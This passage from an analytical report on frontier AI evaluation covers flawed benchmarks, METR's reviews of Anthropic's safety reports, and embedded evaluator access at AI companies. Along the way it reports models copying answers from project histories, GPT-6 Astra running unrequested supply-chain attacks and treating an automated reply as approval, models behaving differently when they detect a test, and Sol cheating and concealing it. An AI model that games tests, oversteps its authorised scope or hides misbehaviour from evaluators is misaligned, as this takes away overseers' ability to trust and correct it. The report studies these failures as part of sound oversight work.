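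Some of the broken tasks are too hard, while others are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent process identified them as the main fault in only 4.1%. A reader therefore can't correct a score simply by dividing it by 0.7.

Models can also look up the answers during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports an investigation by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor found that in 63% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor competes with Anthropic, but it reported a similar drop for its own model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular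 AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding models copying solutions from project histories.

Even scores from one tester on one benchmark may not be comparable over time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels *SWE-bench Verified* as flawed on its page for the benchmark. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a rise in a model's score after the upgrade could come from the harness.

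### Models that outgrow the test

A benchmark with sound tasks and no leaks can still become saturated. METR says on its public time-horizon chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a developer set a threshold at 40 hours, about a working week, these tasks could not distinguish a model just short of the threshold from one well beyond it. Even under METR's usual scoring rule, the confidence interval for Sol runs from well below 16 hours to well above it.

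AISI has had to replace its cyber ranges quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that in April AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and has since built a series of harder ranges. AISI spent five months on one range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. AISI stresses that the results show the models' minimum capabilities.

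Testers can still learn from a saturated test by comparing costs. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, but the newer one cost about 60% less. Separate scores for each type of task also help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, reports that Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where Sol scored 94% and 85%. Astra scored 52% on evasion and Sol 51%, so only the evasion score leaves much room to measure further progress.

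### Capability scores that look like safety scores

Developers also publish scores for truthfulness, ethics and resistance to misuse, and a higher score can seem to show a wider safety margin. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether such benchmarks measure anything other than a model's capability.

The paper starts with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It puts the scores on a common scale and uses principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. This combination accounts for 70.8% of the variation and serves as each model's capabilities score. The paper then measures how closely the models' ranking by this score matches their ranking on a safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical,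 and −100% means it is reversed.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
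| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench look like capability benchmarks too. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the safety benchmarks they studied. A developer could train a larger model, see these scores rise and present the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

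A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. But the developer can't credit that improvement to a safety measure, and other risks may have grown at the same time. Ren and colleagues scored WMDP so that more hazardous knowledge gave a lower score, and more capable models did much worse. A company could therefore accurately report that its new model was more truthful than the last, even though the model had also learned more about pathogens.

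The correlations come from models of 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3 70B, and may not hold for current ones. Ren and colleagues also tentatively suggested that benchmarks of knowledge tend to track capability more closely than benchmarks of behaviour. More recent evidence on behaviour comes from a test of GPT-6 Astra that AISI published on 28 September 2026.

AISI put OpenAI's models in a simulation and looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no real systems were involved. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in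 scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The model often asked for permission, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

In its system card, by contrast, OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol and received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. At launch, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card described independent tests involving such attacks, but the launch announcement did not mention them.

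Both sets of results could be correct. Ordinary coding tasks may seldom give a model a chance to attack anyone, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for this kind of failure. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, which require ability as well as willingness, so Sol may have scored lower partly because it is a weaker hacker. That is probably not the only reason, since AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity. A test of behaviour can partly measure capability, although here the more capable model looks less safe.

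### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This is a particular problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that usually behaves well when it detects a test could look safe without being safe.

Suppose a model attacks systems in 5% of the situations it takes to be real but never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will be 20% of 5%, or 1%. In 300 runs, a tester would expect three attacks instead of 15. More runs would make the estimate of 1% more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

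A test can also overstate the risk, because a model might treat a simulation as a game and do things it wouldn't do to real people. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results, so 29.2% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what the model would do outside the simulation. AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt such behaviour in the real world.

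METR saw Sol show substantial situational awareness and reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits its own alignment tests of Astra. METR found Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch a model cheating and concealing it, OpenAI would probably catch worse behaviour. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection.

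Astra's lower number of flags in OpenAI's simulation could therefore mean that OpenAI improved the model's behaviour or that Astra is better at recognising when someone is watching. The count alone can't show which. METR argues that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't either, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Showing that a margin has gone

A benchmark can show that a model has no safety margin left if the benchmark's tasks are close to the capability threshold and the model genuinely completes them. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests a very similar ability, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs. OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical, so the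 result supported its rating. If OpenAI had claimed that Astra was well short of the threshold, the result would have made that claim hard to defend.

Even this result calls for caution, because the simulated network had no security team, ran without some Windows protections and was smaller and simpler than most real ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Most of these reservations concern how much damage an attacker could do in practice. The misconfigured router matters more for the threshold, because it removed part of the work the models would otherwise have had to do.

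Showing that a margin remains is much harder. Irregular observed no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, which might have suggested some room below the Critical level. AISI then found that the same model could take over a hardened network every time. The targets were different, so both results could be correct, but treating Irregular's finding as a limit on what Astra could do would have been a mistake.

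Sol's failures on Zero Energy have the same weakness, since AISI says that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve results. Sol may also have failed by chance. If it had 12 independent attempts, as the Astra models did, failing all of them would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 92% chance of getting in at least once.

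A low score is stronger evidence of a safety margin if the test is much easier than the harmful task and a model would have to master the easier tasks first. A model that can't fix simple software faults, even with good tools and many attempts, will not soon replace a research department. But frontier models now pass most tests of this kind, and they have passed the cut-off Anthropic had used to rule out that a model could match an entry-level researcher. The tests they still fail tend to be closer in difficulty to the harmful task, and models may soon pass those too. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only about ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of Sol.

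## How external reviewers test a developer's safety claims

No single test can show that a safety margin remains, so a developer usually argues from several kinds of evidence, such as test scores, monitoring records and the opinions of its staff. An external reviewer checks whether this evidence supports the developer's conclusion. METR has published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports, the first in October 2025 and the latest in November 2026. The first three describe the process in enough detail for a reader to follow it from the first draft to the verdict.

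### From draft to verdict

A review can start before the developer has finished its report. In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft of its pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, along with its proposed redactions. Over the next two months, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team questioned Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, read a draft review by another group inside the company, and got permission to talk to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that had tested an early version of Opus 4.

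METR then asked for evidence that was not in the draft. It sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its assessment, including that training had not quietly reduced a relevant ability and that METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen from the model internally. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen these answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, which is a weak check on a whole company, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

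The written questions were more productive. Developers can learn something about a model's aims from the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this is less reliable if training has pressured the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had to take some other answers on trust. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

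METR splits the developer's safety argument into separate claims. For each one, it judges whether the developer has given adequate information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. It also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a particular claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably change the main conclusion. METR recorded no critical issues in its first three reviews.

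Dividing a safety argument into parts lets readers see which conclusions depend on a weak claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers eight routes by which sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 could lead to catastrophe. METR was not convinced that Anthropic's tests would have revealed misaligned goals, because Anthropic had not studied in depth whether the model recognised the tests and behaved differently as a result. METR agreed that five of the routes added little risk, but only "mostly" agreed about the other three, because Anthropic's case for those relied on the tests.

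METR changed some of its judgements after private correspondence with Anthropic during the March review. Anthropic had automatically scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of that 4% by hand, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted to faults in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably less capable of this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments were slightly more likely.

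Reviewers can also check redactions, which other readers cannot judge. METR looks at how much the developer removed, whether the stated reasons are fair, whether the redactions balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them bear on METR's disagreements with the report. In March it examined five passages, four of which Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property, although METR found that one of those four contained only commercially sensitive information. METR thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that part of one passage could have been published with little harm.

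This check covers only what the developer cut from the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it provided only in correspondence.

A developer can revise its report after seeing a draft of the review. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones, then published reviews of both versions of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not. METR (2026) recommends the review of the earlier version because it covers the report as METR first received it. Each review has an appendix on how the two reviews differ, so readers can see which objections Anthropic's revisions resolved.

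### The review of automated research

METR's May 2026 review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May, although it covered a section of only about five pages. Anthropic supplied an unpublished supplement containing an internal review, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster progress, its staff survey questions and details of how it had followed up on the answers.

Anthropic's argument consisted of five main claims, which METR graded as follows in the updated version of its review.

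| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to fully automating research in key fields, with AI research as the early indicator | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
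| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident in the first claim, it will need to write more comprehensive reports | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |

METR agreed with the first and third claims but was uncertain about the second, which connects them. It saw two gaps. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for every other field, assuming that models would automate it before fields such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of how models perform against human experts in different fields. Second, Anthropic had ruled out only the full automation of AI research. METR thought the same dangers could arise if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose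 the direction, because progress could still accelerate enormously.

METR made its most detailed criticisms of the survey, which was the main evidence for the first claim. Anthropic had asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would have got the same result whether every respondent put the chance at 45% or at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

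The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher tier of its safety policy. It placed the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording a minor issue and was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, which it had learned from its own randomised trials with software developers. METR is as cautious about its own surveys. When 349 technical workers told it that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

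At first, three of the 16 respondents thought the model was likely to meet the description within three months and two thought it already could, according to the system card that METR quotes in its March review. Anthropic messaged these five to clarify what they meant. It later wrote that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

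Even a gentle follow-up biases the count if it goes only to people who gave worrying answers, because it can lower the number of those answers but not raise it. Nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misread the question in the opposite direction.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". But Anthropic wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which counted the missing answer as a "no". METR said it would be more accurate to report that one person did not directly answer and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

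METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but left it out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. For the same reason, METR dropped a minor issue, which was that Anthropic's report had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. Anyone could have learned from the system card that five people had changed or clarified their answers, but METR found out about the missing answer only because Anthropic shared details of the follow-up.

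### Why a correct conclusion can lack support

METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion based on everything it knew, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

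Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer initially gives a 10% chance that a model can automate such a field, or odds of 1 to 9. The developer's survey finds nothing alarming. If that result is twice as likely when the model lacks the ability as when it has it, the odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5%. Months of uneventful public use might be 20 times as likely if the model lacks the ability, which would lower the odds to 1 to 360, or about 0.3%. If "very low" means below 1%, the developer's conclusion is right, but the evidence in its report lowered the reviewer's estimate only from 10% to 5%.

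The distinction matters because nobody had months of public use to go on when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so an uneventful record could not have justified the release. That record also doesn't carry over to stronger models. METR notes that its review does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had when METR published the review. A model that only Anthropic's staff use will not build up a public record.

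Conversely, a developer can reason well from its evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's February rating for known biological weapons may be an example. A reviewer who checked only whether the rating followed from the listed safeguards could have approved it without learning that the contractors' filters were off.

### How METR's reviews compare

METR's first three reviews all ended in agreement with Anthropic's main conclusion, but METR's view of the evidence became less favourable.

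| Review | Claim | Access | Verdict | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted draft, internal review, sample test data, checklist answers, one interview | Agrees; the evidence supports the conclusion | Issues fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted draft, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agrees; several supporting claims are weak | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed |
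| May 2026 | Risk from research automated by Opus 4.6 or weaker models is very low | Unpublished supplement, correspondence, material from the March review | Agrees; the evidence is inadequate | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed in anticipation of corrections |

The issue counts are only a rough guide to how much the reports improved, because some issues in the final October review were new and METR decides for itself what counts as a single issue.

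METR relied more on evidence from outside Anthropic with each review. In October, it thought Anthropic's evidence as a whole was rigorous enough to support the company's conclusion. In March, it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it said it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had to rely solely on Anthropic's evidence. The May review concerned a shorter document about a different danger, so some of the difference may come from the subject. But METR had already objected in March that a survey of 16 employees would not reliably catch worrying new abilities.

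The models had become harder to assess. In 2025, Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and METR agreed. METR warned at the time that Anthropic would need ways to show the limits of what models could do over tens or hundreds of hours. Less than five months later, METR found that the main evidence that Opus 4.6's capabilities were limited was a survey of Anthropic staff.

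According to its list of publications, METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Its review of the misalignment section came out on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. Anthropic had rated both risks as low. A heading in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises one METR verdict, probably the October one, as questioning the method but affirming that risk is low. If that is right, METR again judged the argument separately from its conclusion.

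On the same day as the November review, METR published a separate assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. This gave METR much better evidence about the pace of research than the spring survey had.

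METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Zvi reports these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better ones. The post also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research.

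The estimate does not establish whether Cotra is right. Anthropic's threshold is reached when automation doubles the pace of progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If AI accounts for nearly all of the increase, Anthropic is at the threshold. At the top of METR's range, 60% would be enough, because AI alone would have made progress 2.2 times as fast.

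Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply.

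### Assessing several companies at once

When outsiders review a safety report, they respond to claims the developer chose to make. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR instead chose the questions and the period to study, and wrote the assessment itself. It examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally from 16 February to 16 March.

METR organised its findings around what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which reproduces METR's own posts, outlines the procedure. After its tests and analysis, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, but could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed. A private report lets the assessor tell a company about a problem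 even if the details would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish.

This arrangement could still mislead the public if a company refused permission to publish the most worrying evidence. METR flagged only the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, so readers have to trust its judgement of what is important. That is better than trusting four companies that have a stake in the conclusions.

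Findings from a fixed window can also become outdated quickly. METR published about nine weeks after the window closed, and any model that a company started using on 17 March fell outside it. At the pace METR later estimated for Anthropic, a few months could make a big difference, so assessors would need to repeat the exercise often.

### How much assurance a review provides

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit can justify. At each higher level, the auditor works for longer, sees more and relies less on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor examines a system for a limited period with limited access to non-public information, and has to accept much of what the company says. At AAL-4, the auditor verifies claims continuously and has enough access to reach conclusions that would hold even if the company tried to deceive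 the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues put METR's October 2025 review at AAL-1. The other placements below are the author's judgement, not theirs or METR's.

| Assessment | Time | Main reason for the placement | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of October 2025 | About 10 weeks | Mostly documents and written answers | AAL-1 |
| Review of March 2026 | About 4 weeks | Documents and written answers, with METR's own test results | AAL-1 |
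| Review of May 2026 | 9 weeks | Summaries of key evidence; no interviews described | AAL-1 |
| Frontier Risk Report | One-month window | Direct tests of internal models at four companies | High AAL-1 |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | About 11 weeks | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |

METR's two reviews of the August report are the same kind of exercise as the first three, so AAL-1 is a reasonable starting point for them too.

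The length of a review is a poor guide to its assurance level. METR spent about as long on its October 2025 review as on collecting data for the November 2026 assessment, but for the assessment it could analyse internal records instead of relying mainly on Anthropic's account of them. None of this work comes close to AAL-3 or AAL-4. In every case METR depended on companies to provide genuine and reasonably complete information, and it stopped after a set period. Such a review may find a miscounted survey answer, but it would not reliably detect deliberate concealment.

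### Auditing without an agreed standard

One objection to calling these reviews audits is that there is no agreed standard for them. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write. AI has no comparable rules for how many employees a developer should survey, how often a filter may fail or what counts as a "very low" risk. Two competent reviewers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same report, and a developer could pick the more lenient reviewer. A favourable review might also give the public more confidence than the work behind it justifies.

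The outcome of METR's May review depended heavily on METR's own rules. METR calls a problem "critical" only if it would make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. Because outside evidence already led METR to agree with the conclusion, it recorded no critical issues, but it said it would probably have classed some as critical without that evidence. The same section might have failed under a standard that required a developer to prove its case in its own report.

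A reviewer can check a developer's own claims without a full standard. Under the definition that Brundage and colleagues use, confirming a company's stated information can be enough to count as an audit. METR did not need an industry rule to see that a missing answer is not a "no", or that ruling out full automation does not rule out a large acceleration. Anthropic did not need one to find that its own answer about training pressure was probably wrong.

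If reviewers check only a developer's own claims, a company that makes few claims, or vague ones, gives them little to contradict and could get a cleaner review than a company that discloses more. Reviewers also need the company to define its terms. Anthropic wrote its own threshold for accelerated research and METR measured the acceleration, but people can still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

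Reviewers could settle some of this with narrow rules long before anyone agrees on a complete standard. If a developer uses a survey to rule out a dangerous ability, the rules could require it to offer answer options well below 50%, follow up reassuring answers as well as worrying ones, and report anyone who did not answer. Each rule would address a fault METR found in a survey of 16 people, and a reviewer could check compliance without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

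## Who controls auditors' access, pay and publication

Rules about surveys or filters only help a reviewer who can see the survey answers and filter logs. The developer usually decides whether to give this access in a private agreement, which also sets who does the review, how long it lasts, who pays for it and what the public can read.

Each of these terms can change the finding without anyone lying. For example, Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractors' exchanges for eleven months. Only someone with access to the company's internal traffic could have found the gap, so a narrow scope would have hidden it. An auditor chosen for expertise in biology might have tested the model's answers and never asked about traffic. An auditor with the logs but only five days might have checked only the main channel. Even after finding the gap, an auditor hoping for more work might have softened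 the wording. A redaction could have removed the number of exchanges, and a veto could have kept the whole finding private.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Both companies also signed a White House accord that includes a pledge on independent assessment. By mid-November each had published terms, and the two sets differ considerably.

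### Levels of access

The EU code of practice asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it, but does not explain what is appropriate in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a phrase in the code.

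| Level | Model access | Information | Phrase in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Releases with significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

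With black-box access, evaluators can send requests to the model and read its answers, and sometimes the reasoning it writes first. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internal activity and train the model further. These access levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels in the previous section, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

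Deeper access can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes" at least once, while one who can see the model's probabilities could read the figure from a single attempt. Long answers are harder to measure this way, because a model can express the same dangerous content in many different words.

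The time evaluators have with a model matters as much as the depth of their access. Charnock and colleagues found that this time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but have little chance to design new ones, find their faults and rerun them. Three days of white-box access might therefore be less useful than a month of black-box access.

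The researchers matched the levels to the code using their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. The match also leaves the developer with discretion, because a company that calls its new model a minor update can argue that AL1 is enough. An evaluator with AL1 access may then struggle to show that the update was not minor.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had started to get employee-like access. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers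 employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

METR is in the top tier of a scheme that Anthropic is still developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
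| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It held a veto over METR's March 2026 review but did not use it. Even an unused veto can distort the public record, because readers see only the reviews a company allowed and can't tell how many it blocked. An evaluator who knows about the veto may also write more cautiously. Under the new terms, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR has said its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

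The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio has a weaker position. CNA reports that Anthropic has placed it in the first tier, where it is checking what the company wrote in August about chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has published reports on pre-release models independently of their developers, including one on GPT-5.5, and plans to keep doing so when transparency or integrity requires it. In the first tier, however, it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. People would at least notice if the review never appeared, because Anthropic has announced it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

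Even under METR's terms, the small number of reviewers is a problem. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow a process developed over decades, while six people with an employee's access also have an employee's volume of documents to review. They will leave some documents unread, so it matters whether METR or Anthropic decides what they read first.

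### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company calling this "deep access". Each organisation gets only what its task requires.

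Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developer. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed this kind of design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Six people are more likely to reach a firm answer to a narrow question than if they had to examine the whole company.

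OpenAI has to agree to the models, periods and questions that Apollo examines, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Suppose a model attempted subversion in one month of the past year, and the evaluators can see three months of records. If they choose the months at random, they have a one in four chance of including the right one. If the company knows about the attempt and proposes the months, it could leave that one out. OpenAI may not intend to do this, but readers can't judge whether the selection is representative unless they know who made it and how.

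METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own tests. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. According to the blogger thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

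Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training. It cannot tell the public what it finds about models that stay inside the company. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, including a review of how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but thezvi thinks it resembles contract work. It gives the public little independent evidence about OpenAI's claims, although Goodfire plans to publish some findings.

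thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An outsider would need such a check to find a problem like Anthropic's contractor gap, where the company had suitable filters but had not turned them on. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended in September that developers start with their monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It also recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. OpenAI's pilots cover parts of this list for weeks or months.

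OpenAI had already tried an embedded arrangement over the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. The table compares the terms of that pilot with two of the newer agreements.

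| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Internal monitoring of agents |
| Length | From October 2026 | Four months | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
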